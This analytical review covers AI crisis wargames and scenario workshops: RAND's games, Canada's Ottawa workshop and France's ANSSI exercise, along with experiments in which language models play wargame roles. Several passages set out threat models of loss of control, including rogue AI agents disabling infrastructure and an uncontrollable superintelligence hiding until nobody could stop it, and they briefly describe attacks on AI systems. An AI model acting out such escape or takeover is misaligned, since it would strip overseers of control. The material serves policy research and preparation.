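The seven games in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* took place between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China uses an online influence campaign to exploit Americans' anger about job losses and fears about AI safety, and physical attacks on AI infrastructure follow. Players struggled to distinguish real protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. They also found that state and local officials might face the crisis first, without clear communication from Washington.

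According to RAND, China's messages succeeded because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. RAND therefore treats public trust as a national security issue and recommends that AI companies make credible safety commitments. Such commitments are usually about preventing accidents, so maintaining public trust is a different reason to care whether companies keep them.

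RAND has also run these exercises in Europe. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games that took place in Europe or used European scenarios. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three further sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed these sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each session had 15 to 20 officials, who were much closer to real decision-makers than the players in most runs of Robot Insurgency.

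The officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional AI model. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer would mean admitting a mistake and damaging a company the country regarded as a strategic asset. The government also couldn't assess the model reliably, so it depended on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased risk assessments.

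In the second turn, a competitor publicly released the weights of an equally capable model with few safety measures. The government had some influence over FlowGPT's developer, but this was little use against a model that anyone could download. Of all RAND's scenarios, this one perhaps most directly challenges agreements with individual companies, since one developer outside the agreement undid much of its value.

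Participants had no prior definition of a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about whether they were in one. They wanted agreed thresholds, reviews of how exposed their infrastructure was, and technical staff who could evaluate AI independently. They also wanted developers to share more information, and Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding and contracts as leverage to get it. International rules would help only if governments could activate them quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow.

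### What players asked for again and again

Several needs came up in very different crises, while others came up in only one scenario or one pair of scenarios. The table includes both needs that players stated directly and needs that RAND's researchers inferred from the discussions.

| Need | Where it came up |
|---|---|
| Better official knowledge of what AI systems can do | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise, Societal Warfare, the economic games, the exercises with European officials |
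| Working arrangements with AI companies before a crisis | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Societal Warfare, the economic games, the exercises with European officials |
| Plans written in advance | Almost every scenario |
| Coordination with other countries | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Societal Warfare, the economic games, the exercises with European officials |
| Faster attribution | Robot Insurgency and Societal Warfare; also unresolved in Cyber Surprise |
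| Stronger infrastructure | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, the exercises with European officials |
| Off switches for robots and vehicles | Robot Insurgency |
| More capital, energy and data for AI companies | Two Moonshots |
| Biological surveillance | Viral Uplift |
| Emergency spending and income support | The economic games |

The method produces some of this repetition. Notetakers listen for playbooks in every session, so RAND's reports are likely to recommend them. Players also ask for the facts that a scenario withholds. If it hides the attacker's identity, they will ask for better attribution, and if it opens with a company's unproven claim, they will ask for technical experts.

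The need for governments to understand AI systems is still the most persuasive item in the table. It came up whether the problem was a cyberattack, a race with China or mass unemployment, and both American analysts and officials in three European countries felt it. RAND's scenario writers made it hard to know what an AI system could do, but real governments often have the same difficulty because most of the expertise is in private companies. Independent evaluation is also a step towards verification, since inspectors can't enforce limits on systems they don't understand.

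Players agreed much less about what to do with such knowledge. Besides the argument over racing China, players in the economic games saw that adopting AI quickly could destabilise the country, while slowing down could leave it behind economically and geopolitically, and they found no easy answer. The European officials had to consider whether to share intelligence about the threat only with close allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries.

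It is easier to agree on gathering information than on limiting AI. Few people in a two-hour discussion would oppose better intelligence, but a limit on AI models would hurt companies, scientists and perhaps the country's position against China. RAND's exercises are therefore fairly good evidence that officials would welcome help preparing for a crisis, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to a treaty or strict regulation.

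### The cross-scenario analysis

In October 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that RAND would combine the results of its scenarios, as did Girven. RAND has now done part of this. Besides the studies of economic effects and European games, it has published *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which covers 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. The five scenarios are Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, European Energy, and one about energy on the Korean Peninsula.

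The five don't include Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots or Viral Uplift, even though Smith and colleagues designed Robot Insurgency partly to study loss of control. As of October 2026, RAND doesn't appear to have published a comparison of all its scenarios, so the table above can't replace a systematic count of how often each request came up and who made it.

Adding up the games in RAND's reports may also count some twice, because the loss-of-control and economic studies, which cover 26 games each, both include Business and Civil Society. Even with no overlap, the reports would cover only about 110 games, and RAND says it has run hundreds.

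It would be more informative to rerun a scenario after giving players something they had asked for, as Smith and colleagues proposed for Robot Insurgency. One group might be able to identify the attacker quickly, while another might begin with better-protected infrastructure. If players who knew by the first evening that a rogue AI was responsible stopped preparing for war with China, that would be some evidence that faster attribution improves decisions. RAND doesn't appear to have published such a comparison, and even a favourable result wouldn't show whether the better decisions would stop the AI. To test that, RAND would have to let players' choices change the second turn.

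## Government and think-tank workshops that compare several futures

Each group in a RAND session advises on a single crisis, so its advice may suit only that crisis. A scenario workshop can show whether people would want the same policy in a different future. The best-documented workshop on advanced AI took place in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

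*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the scenarios used in a full-day workshop and summarises the discussions, but doesn't mention any assigned roles, opposing teams or adjudication. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of AI companies.

CIGI had sent participants a background paper on the scenarios beforehand. This saves time, but people then arrive with the organisers' view of the problem. Two weeks later in Washington, an American think tank similarly used its own research to prepare participants for a crisis simulation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025).

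### Choosing five futures out of thirty

The Ottawa scenarios combine three uncertainties about the year 2030. AI could be at any of five levels, from barely better than today to superintelligent. People might or might not be able to control it reliably. The most advanced systems could belong to many developers, to two, or to one. Together these make 30 possible futures, far too many to cover in one day.

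Cass-Beggs and da Mota cut the list to five futures, favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them. They skipped futures that stop at AGI because they expect that anyone with AGI could run many fast copies of it and reach superintelligence almost immediately. They also treated a plateau and steady fast progress as much the same, because people living through a plateau couldn't be sure it would last.

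| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but more reliable and very widely used | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Encourage adoption and strengthen defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Beats people at many computer tasks; AGI may be one breakthrough away | Critical systems fail, or people gradually lose their say in decisions | Agree on limits to adoption and prepare to pause work on AGI |
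| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences that people can control | War between their owners | Cooperate to prevent conflict |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence that people can control | Permanent tyranny | Build checks on whoever owns it, perhaps through shared international control |
| Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) | One or more superintelligences that nobody can control | Human extinction | Stop anyone from building one |

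Two of the five scenarios assume that people can control a superintelligence, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider highly unlikely by 2030. They included these scenarios because some companies and policymakers are counting on such control.

None of the Ottawa scenarios is mainly about less capable AI that escapes control. The Precarious Precipice includes some risk of this, but the researchers assumed that weaker systems would be easier to control and concentrated on other dangers. RAND's Robot Insurgency comes close to this case. A government that relied on the Ottawa scenarios alone might prepare for terrorists and extinction but think too little about AI agents that disable a power network.

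The workshop's main finding is that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. A commentary published by the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian forum for security experts, cites the workshop for this conclusion. But participants couldn't have learned how likely such systems are, because the scenarios assumed them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota make a better argument that even a 5% chance within five years would be too dangerous to ignore. This is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on the workshop.

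### What participants said about each future

The published summary covers seven discussions because the organisers split Hypercompetition into one version with companies in charge and another with states in charge, and split Hyperpower into an American version and a Chinese one. As a result, five of the seven discussions were about superintelligence.

In the AI Stall discussion, participants thought the spread of existing AI would transform national security even if the technology hardly improved. They worried that job losses would cause unrest just as AI was making it easier for individuals to carry out attacks, and that security services might be too set in their ways to notice. In the Precarious Precipice discussion, participants feared that people would forget how to do work they had handed over to machines. Participants suggested licences for AI developers, income and housing support,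 and a system for reporting AI incidents modelled on aviation safety.

When companies owned the superintelligences, some participants expected governments to attempt nationalisation as soon as they understood what was at stake. They recommended agreeing on the terms in advance, much as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising advise the United States to prepare its legal options early. When two rival states controlled the superintelligences, participants feared that one might misjudge the other's lead and strike first. They considered export controls on AI technology necessary but wanted governments to design them carefully, because they could add to the tension.

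Ottawa participants who imagined the United States as the sole owner of a superintelligence saw nuclear war as the main risk. They thought a rival might attack before the gap in power grew too wide, which is also why the second-placed bloc often attacked in Intelligence Rising. They reached this view without dice or a facilitator's rulings, so it isn't just a product of that game's rules. But it is still a prediction by Western experts, who may have read the same books and papers as the game's designers. The participants also imagined the United States pretending to destroy its system while secretly continuing to use it, which is a good reason to doubt any agreement without verification.

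The discussion of Chinese ownership was much bleaker. Some participants called it the worst thing that could happen, a few thought it would mean the end of the world, and nobody named a benefit. Several explained that the United States was Canada's ally and shared its values. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested Canada should hope to be on America's good side.

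This pair of scenarios uses the method well because only the owner differs. If participants had feared only concentrated power, they would have found the two futures about equally frightening. Their answers show how much a policy's appeal depends on who they expect to benefit. An official who proposes American control of a superintelligence but would never accept Chinese control may be asking Beijing to accept something just as frightening.

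In the Rogue ASI discussion, participants considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but recognised that this would cause mass starvation. They proposed stockpiles, backup systems that work without computers, and "kill switches" for AI agents. Above all, they wanted international agreements to prevent a rogue superintelligence from existing. Cass-Beggs and da Mota agree that prevention is far safer than a late response, because it might hide until nobody could stop it.

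### Comparing answers across futures

When the same people judge a policy in every future, differences between groups don't affect the comparison, but it's unclear how far the Ottawa workshop did this. Participants worked in breakout groups, and the summary doesn't record who discussed which scenario. If different groups discussed the American and Chinese versions of Hyperpower, the contrast between the two may partly reflect who was in each group. All the participants could compare scenarios in the closing session, where one observed that the riskiest futures were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands.

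Like the study of Intelligence Rising, the summary uses phrases such as "some participants" and "many contributors" instead of giving counts. In a better test, every participant would have privately scored the same ten policies in all five scenarios, before and after the discussion. The workshop was held under the Chatham House Rule, but organisers could publish the average scores without breaking it.

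### Actions for every future and bets on one

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their recommendations into "no regrets" actions and "necessary bets", which matter most in a particular scenario. The no-regrets list includes:

- protecting digital systems from cyberattack and limiting access to tools for making biological agents
- monitoring AI incidents and planning a coordinated response to emergencies
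- protecting whistleblowers who reveal dangerous AI systems
- supporting workers who lose their jobs to AI
- limiting AI's role in key military decisions
- building a shared understanding of AI risks with other countries, including rivals
- keeping copies of important knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown.

The label slightly overstates how widely these policies apply, because a policy qualifies if it would be useful in "all or multiple scenarios". Offline archives would be invaluable if officials had to switch off the internet to contain a rogue AI, but much less useful if AI progress stalled. Better cyberdefences fit the label better, since attackers can misuse even today's AI. Players in RAND's exercises also asked for them.

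Governments would normally carry out no-regrets policies now and only prepare the bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend implementing both as soon as possible because AI may improve too suddenly for governments to wait. They consider the cost modest compared with the stakes.

But some of the bets conflict. The researchers would remove regulatory obstacles to AI adoption in case of a stall, but agree on international limits to it in case of the Precarious Precipice. Antitrust law could help prevent a single company from becoming a Hyperpower, but it might also leave more companies racing each other, and in the Rogue ASI scenario the careful companies lose that race to reckless ones. To choose between such bets, a government has to decide how likely each future is, which the workshop wasn't designed to estimate.

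### One policy in two futures

Some invented numbers show how the value of encouraging adoption can change. Suppose the Canadian government pays electricity companies to let AI run the grid. In the AI Stall, the AI does narrow, well-understood work and saves $400 million a year. A serious failure would cost $10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $100 million a year and the programme is worth $300 million a year.

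In the Precarious Precipice scenario, more capable AI saves $600 million a year, but it also acts with less supervision and deals with other companies' AI agents in untested ways. The engineers who could have run the grid by hand have retired, so a failure would now cost $20 billion. With a 5% chance of failure each year, the country's expected loss is $1 billion a year, $400 million more than the same programme saves.

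The government could also spend $100 million a year on engineers who practise running the grid without AI. Suppose they would limit the damage from any failure to $5 billion.

| Programme | Annual value in the AI Stall | Annual value in the Precarious Precipice |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | +$300 million | −$400 million |
| AI plus trained engineers | +$250 million | +$250 million |

The engineers reduce the programme's value by $50 million a year if AI stalls, but increase it by $650 million if it doesn't. Assuming these are the only two possible futures, the engineers are worth paying for if the chance of the Precarious Precipice is above about 7%. Officials who put that chance at 20% and at 80% can therefore support the same programme for different reasons. Comparing the futures also helps improve the policy, because the need for engineers is easy to miss when planning only for a stall.

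### Nobody to refuse or cheat

A country would find it harder to keep its engineers if rival countries were saving money by dismissing theirs. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect this kind of pressure in the Precarious Precipice. Countries may fall behind if they adopt AI slowly, or become dependent on systems they can't trust if they adopt it too fast. A country may be unable to stay at a safe level alone, so the researchers recommend international limits.

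But nobody in Ottawa played a foreign minister who signs such an agreement and quietly ignores it. The two AI 2027 games about a pause also changed the starting conditions, but the other players in those games could resist.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota also chose not to limit their recommendations to what is politically possible today. They point out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic suddenly made drastic policies acceptable. This is a good reason to have ambitious plans ready, but since the recommendations weren't limited in this way, the workshop is only weak evidence that a government would adopt them.

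Organisers could combine the two methods fairly easily. They might hold a morning workshop to find a policy that seems worthwhile in several futures, then spend the afternoon playing out two of those futures while one team tries to get around the policy.

### Scenarios without participants

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They consulted experts while building the scenarios but didn't ask anyone to play them. They also used morphological analysis, which lists the values each uncertain factor could take and looks for combinations that fit together. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates, and each has two endings.

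The Plateau scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has two very different endings. AI progress has slowed, and a fictional company called FrontierAI tries one last time for a breakthrough, using five times as much computing power as anyone has used for a public model. In one ending, the attempt achieves little. Investors lose interest, but people still benefit from cheap AI tools, and large organisations learn to defend themselves against AI-assisted crime.

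In the other ending, FrontierAI succeeds and a rival soon publishes the weights of a comparable model. The rival has added safeguards, but a research group removes them, and hackers use the unprotected versions to overwhelm small businesses and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then ban the publication of large models, but the ones already online cannot be recalled.

A European official could use these endings to examine a policy of promoting models with public weights. The policy would give public services cheap, adaptable software in the first ending and help criminals in the second. The think tank's Big AI scenario illustrates the risk of an early ban. In that scenario, the United States moves to restrict open models after a series of deepfake scandals, and a few companies take control of the market. In one version, they become too powerful for governments to challenge.

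An official can learn this in an afternoon of reading, without bringing 30 people together. But as in the AI Futures Project's stories, the writers decide how everybody reacts. In the story about hackers, the company hesitates before publishing its weights, and European governments do nothing because they value open models. Someone playing a European minister in a game might have stepped in.

In Shamir and colleagues' exercises, officials had to respond to a similar release. Their ideas for protecting vulnerable infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on critical systems. They found that specific advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than a general warning or silence. People who have to manage a crisis may be more likely to notice practical details like this than people reading about one.

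Written sets of scenarios can also help a government question its assumptions before it has chosen any policies. The Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, whose staff facilitated two of the Ottawa groups, has published four scenarios for this purpose. Its *Foresight on AI* (2026) presents them as tools for policymakers rather than predictions.

### Official exercises on attacks against AI systems

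Governments have also held exercises on nearer-term problems. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, organised one on 11 February 2025, during the country's AI Action Summit. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports that 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, plus 50 facilitators and observers. ANSSI believed that AI and cybersecurity specialists cooperated too little and wanted them to work through a crisis together.

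The exercise had two storylines. In one, criminals exploited a flaw in an AI office assistant to steal confidential data from a fictional finance company. In the other, attackers working for a state had tampered with the AI that monitored an airport's security cameras, and a false alarm led to an evacuation. Participants used 11 guiding questions to discuss how to respond.

They concluded that an AI system is first of all an information system, so organisations should begin with ordinary security measures. They also recommended measures specific to AI, such as:

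- auditing the suppliers of models and data
- protecting model weights and training data
- testing a limited version of a system before deploying it widely
- recording an AI's decisions so that investigators can find out what went wrong
- adding AI to existing crisis plans.

These recommendations support the goal of securing AI laboratories, but participants didn't have to pay for the measures or slow down a product to carry them out. The storylines also involve human attackers and present-day AI, so the exercise provides little evidence on treaties or AGI. ANSSI has published the scenario and materials in English for anyone to use, which may be the exercise's most useful feature. If other countries ran the same exercise, researchers could compare what their participants recommended.

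The US government and private companies held their first joint exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour simulation of an incident involving an AI system. Participants said an attack on such a system would require a different response from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

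CISA has since held a second exercise. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists better information sharing and cooperation with companies among its aims, and CISA promises to put the lessons into a playbook. But CISA kept some details of the first exercise private, and the public information about participants' decisions is too limited to show whether the cooperation would work in a real emergency.

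The UK AI Security Institute helped develop the exercises for German, Dutch and French officials, but the UK government doesn't appear to have published findings from a similar AI crisis exercise for its own ministers. EU institutions don't appear to have done so either. Secrecy can be justified, because a list of a government's weaknesses would help its enemies, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether an exercise changed any plans.

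Even in Canada, where the record is unusually full, the workshop's effect on policy is hard to see. The opinions in the Ottawa report are those of Cass-Beggs and da Mota, and the government doesn't appear to have said which recommendations it accepts. Canada published a new AI strategy in June 2026, 15 months after the workshop. According to the Network for Strategic Analysis, the strategy calls for some sovereign AI capabilities but doesn't address security or military issues.

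## Experiments on role-play and on AI models as players

The experts in Ottawa predicted what rival countries would do. In a game, players act out the conflict as the rivals. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, used real conflicts that had already ended to test which method gives better forecasts.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. Its executives role-played the managers of the country's generating companies to see how they would behave in a new market. The executives ignored the result because it clashed so badly with their beliefs. One of the company's managers later admitted that the role-play had been right and that ignoring it had hurt them.

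### Role-play against other forecasts

Green gave participants a short description of a conflict, usually with the names changed, and a list of decisions the parties might have made. One group, mostly students, picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same.

Other students role-played the conflict. Each read one role and then the description, and negotiated with the students playing the other roles. They usually had an hour or less. The group's decision counted as its forecast.

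The first study covered six conflicts. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped one of them and added three. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for these eight conflicts.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists want government money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
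| American football players want a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel executives argue over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over a river | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
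| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in all eight, which surprised people. Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong had asked 77 academics, students and practitioners what they expected, and the median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

Repeating a role-play improved accuracy further. Between 10 and 22 groups played each conflict, and the most common result was correct for seven of the eight conflicts. This supports running the same AI scenario many times, although RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times, fewer than Green ran any conflict.

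The role-players also didn't need to be experts. In one session on the nurses' strike, ten people with relevant experience, including union negotiators and professional mediators, played in two groups. Neither group reached an agreement in 90 minutes, but both then predicted the actual decision, as did 16 of the 20 student groups. Two groups are too few for a proper comparison, but the result is mildly reassuring about exercises in which junior analysts play cabinet members.

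### Criticism and replies

Other researchers suggested that Green's first set of conflicts might have been unsuitable for game theory. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green replied that his conclusion stood and invited supporters of game theory to repeat the research. He also chose the three later conflicts to match types that game theorists had written about. The game theorists' accuracy on these was 39%, higher than before, compared with 63% for role-play.

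Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argued that the design had actually favoured the game theorists. He wasn't an independent judge, because his own experiments had supplied some of the data. He also argued that the conflict about a drug company's board, which Green later dropped, should be excluded because nobody played the other side. That is a fair reason, but it was the only conflict in which the game theorists beat the role-players, by 84% to 76%.

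Green acknowledges that the game theorists don't seem to have built formal models, so he may have tested their intuition more than their theory. This limitation matters little for AI exercises, where the alternative to a game is usually an expert's opinion. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that experts who used no formal method were right about a third of the time. Forecasters who systematically compared a conflict with similar past ones were right 45% of the time.

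A more serious weakness is that the sample has only eight conflicts, and Green can't show that they are typical. For most of them, the researchers wrote the list of possible decisions after the conflict had ended. Someone who knows the outcome may unintentionally include details that point to it. Green called for more tests on unresolved conflicts.

### Why AI is a harder case

Armstrong's 2001 review of role-playing studies found that the method predicts best when two parties in conflict respond to large changes. AGI would be a large change, but most AI games have more than two parties, and they differ from Green's experiments in other ways that should lower our confidence in their predictions.

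The students could draw on ordinary experience, since most people have argued about money or worried about losing face, and those feelings probably work much the same way in a strike. Players in AI scenarios have less to draw on, because nobody has commanded a superintelligence or watched a rival finish one. Players in Intelligence Rising found it hard even to play a president from a different party.

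Green's participants also chose from a short list that included something close to the real decision. In an AI game, the decision that matters may be one nobody has thought of. The artists' protest is perhaps the best warning, because few people expected the government to give in to the artists' demands. Role-play did better than the other methods, but 10 of the 14 groups still missed the exact outcome.

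Errors also accumulate over a long game. Suppose players have a 62% chance of matching each real decision, provided they matched the previous ones. Their chance of matching four decisions is 0.62⁴, or about 15%. Green's groups had to predict only one decision. Role-play also can't predict things that don't depend on anybody's choice, such as whether an AI system is safe or whether inspectors have the tools to find a hidden data centre.

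The experiments therefore support some findings better than others. Green tested situations fairly close to a government responding to a treaty offer or a company responding to a demand for audits, so players' choices in those cases probably deserve more weight than an expert's unaided guess. Nothing in the table is nearly as close to the decision a state would face the day before its rival deploys a superintelligence.

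### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Human players are expensive, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models, AI systems that produce text in response to written instructions. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models playing the same wargame. The researchers ran 80 games per model for each version of the instructions. One copy of the model wrote the parts of all six members of a team.

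In the game, small Chinese militia boats surround an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. Teams advise the president on when to fire and whether to use a new AI weapon. Regardless of their advice, the weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the teams recommend a response. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training, and whether China wanted to escalate.

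The table shows how many of the 21 possible actions each model chose about as often as the experts did. It also shows how often a team became aggressive in the second move after acting to calm the situation in the first.

| Players | Actions matching the experts | Aggression after a calming first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 86% |

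GPT-3.5 matched the experts most often, but it was also more likely than the other two models to fire on the Chinese boats. Counting matching actions gives that choice the same weight as any other. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they weren't simply more warlike than people.

The models' discussions were much less humanlike than their decisions. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing a whole team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. Longer simulated discussions did make the models choose more aggressive actions, so an organiser could change the result by asking for a longer discussion.

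All three models are now old, so these figures don't describe current models. Newer models may well argue more convincingly, but that wouldn't prove they make the choices experts would. The researchers have published their materials, so others can repeat the test.

### Automating an open-ended game

While the Taiwan game used a fixed list of actions, Snow Globe, free software from the American technology group IQT Labs, lets players attempt anything they can describe in words. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) explains how it works.

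For each player, the software gives a language model the scenario, the story so far and a description of that player's character, and prompts it to generate the character's actions. The model then acts as facilitator and combines all the plans into an account of what happens next, which becomes the start of the following turn. It is instructed to include unexpected consequences, so it adds events that no player ordered, such as riots. Because the model's output is partly random, no two runs are the same. People can also take over any role, including the facilitator's.

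Hogan and Brennen tried the software on HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about accidents involving AI. In their example, a company's chess-playing robot breaks the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The model, playing the company's management, apologises, offers to support the child's treatment and promises an investigation. In the next development, employees are furious because many of them learned about the accident online, and the model promises open forums and better training.

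A small group of people might need 20 minutes or more for this exercise, while the software finished in under a minute. Its answers are sensible but rather generic, and the model never has to choose between its many promises. Hogan and Brennen don't compare them with a human group's answers, so the example shows that the software can complete an exercise but doesn't show that it plays like a real company.

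Their second test involved two fictional nuclear-armed countries that both claim the same province. The researchers told each leader either to avoid war at all costs (a "dove") or to put national aims first, even if that meant war (a "hawk"). They ran each combination 20 times.

| Leaders | Runs with armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| One dove, one hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

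The characters clearly mattered in Hogan and Brennen's experiment, unlike in Lamparth and colleagues' Taiwan game. The instructions may explain the difference, because Hogan and Brennen told a leader directly which goals could justify war, while the Taiwan game only described the players' personalities. A model that starts more wars when told that war is acceptable is following instructions, which is necessary for a useful game but tells us little about real leaders.

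Even with 20 runs, a gap at least as large as the one between one conflict and four would arise by chance about a third of the time. The jump to 14 is much harder to explain by chance. Hogan and Brennen warn against taking the raw probabilities too seriously.

### An AI-played Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an exercise run by the National Security Institute at George Mason University in November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model by then, played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, the crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, in the Arctic.

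Each turn, the AI had to weigh Russia's priorities, the views of its institutions and the risk of escalation before making one national decision. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that portrayed Norway as the aggressor. Some NATO players then wanted to keep pushing, while others feared losing the public argument.

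The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found this behaviour coherent and often recognisable, but thought the AI was too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or reacted out of all proportion, and its military and ministries worked together without friction. The institute's instructions partly caused this, because they penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions in more detail than its president's personality.

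The AI also made factual mistakes. It cited a maritime convention to justify a safety zone, but the convention doesn't provide for one. The Latvian attaché noticed this during play. The AI rarely explained why it had rejected other options, so players struggled to judge its intentions.

No human team played Russia in the same scenario, so we can't tell whether people would have done better. Experts' judgments of what looks Russian are also a weaker test than Green's comparison of forecasts with real decisions. Still, the AI's excessive caution is a useful warning for anyone who wants an AI to play China in a game about a treaty. An AI player that always weighs costs calmly may keep an agreement that a frightened or humiliated leader would break.

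### A thousand runs of one model

Suppose a researcher has one model play both Washington and Beijing in a verified pause, and Beijing cheats in 700 of 1,000 runs. The result looks very precise because the random error is only about 1.4 percentage points, compared with about 14 for 10 runs with the same share of cheating. This error is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of runs with cheating and *n* is the number of runs.

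But those 1.4 points measure uncertainty about what the model writes. If the model overstates Beijing's likelihood of cheating by 20 points, the result will still be about 20 points too high after a million runs. Each new group of human players at least brings in different people, while every run of the model comes from the same training.

Models also differ in how they play. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) found in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* that the small model Mistral 7B often favoured negotiation even when its assigned character should not have, while GPT-3.5 did this less. A researcher who chose Mistral might therefore conclude that treaties are easy to reach.

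Repetition is more useful for comparisons. The researcher could run the pause 500 times with strong inspections and 500 times with weak ones, changing nothing else. If the model exaggerates cheating equally in both, the exaggeration cancels out and the difference between them is still informative. The Taiwan game gives this some support. GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts on only about half the actions, but their results led to the same conclusions about all three conditions. China's attitude changed what teams did, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training didn't. However, two of those three agreements are findings of no effect, which are easy to get by chance in a modest sample.

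Many runs can also uncover rare events. If a model playing a signatory cheats in a certain way in 1% of games, perhaps by moving its chips to a country outside the treaty, ten runs have only about a 10% chance of showing it, while 300 runs have a 95% chance. A designer can then ask inspectors whether the trick would work, even though the 1% is meaningless as a forecast. Automated runs could also reveal before a human session that one rule decides every game. Repeating the test with other models and differently worded instructions would show which results depend on the model or the wording.

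Researchers could test whether models can forecast real decisions by giving them conflicts like Green's. They would need to avoid his actual cases, because a modern model's training data may include accounts of the events and even Green's answers. Green excluded people who recognised a conflict, but it is hard to tell whether a model is drawing on such accounts. The safest test would use disputes that are still unresolved and have human groups play them at the same time.

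A model's own tendencies are worth measuring in one case, when a government plans to consult it. Lamparth and colleagues expect governments to try language models for war planning and crisis decisions. If a ministry plans to ask a particular model whether a rival is breaking a treaty, running that model a thousand times beforehand could reveal whether it tends to recommend patience or attack.

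## How rules, facilitators and players shaped the findings

Every run of a language model repeats that model's bias. Exercises with human players can also repeat a bias, because the rules stay the same from group to group and the same facilitator often interprets them. If a rule makes treaties fragile, treaties will break in game after game, and the repeated result will look like evidence that real treaties are fragile.

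Two games played at RAND in the 1950s show how much a game's design can matter. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of early political wargames, describes how rival divisions each built a "Cold War Game". The mathematicians simplified world politics to fit game theory, while the social scientists let players act freely in a much more realistic world. Players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' version. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing the Middle East, then occupied both countries.

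Players never used nuclear weapons in the social scientists' version. W. P. Davison later recalled that they felt a crushing sense of responsibility. Some who had called for bold policies in print played as cautiously as the leaders they had criticised.

According to the history, realism led to this restraint by making players feel the weight of their decisions. That may be right, but the mathematicians and the social scientists were different people, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the design from that of the players. Someone who had watched only one of the two games could have formed a confident but mistaken view of how leaders treat nuclear weapons.

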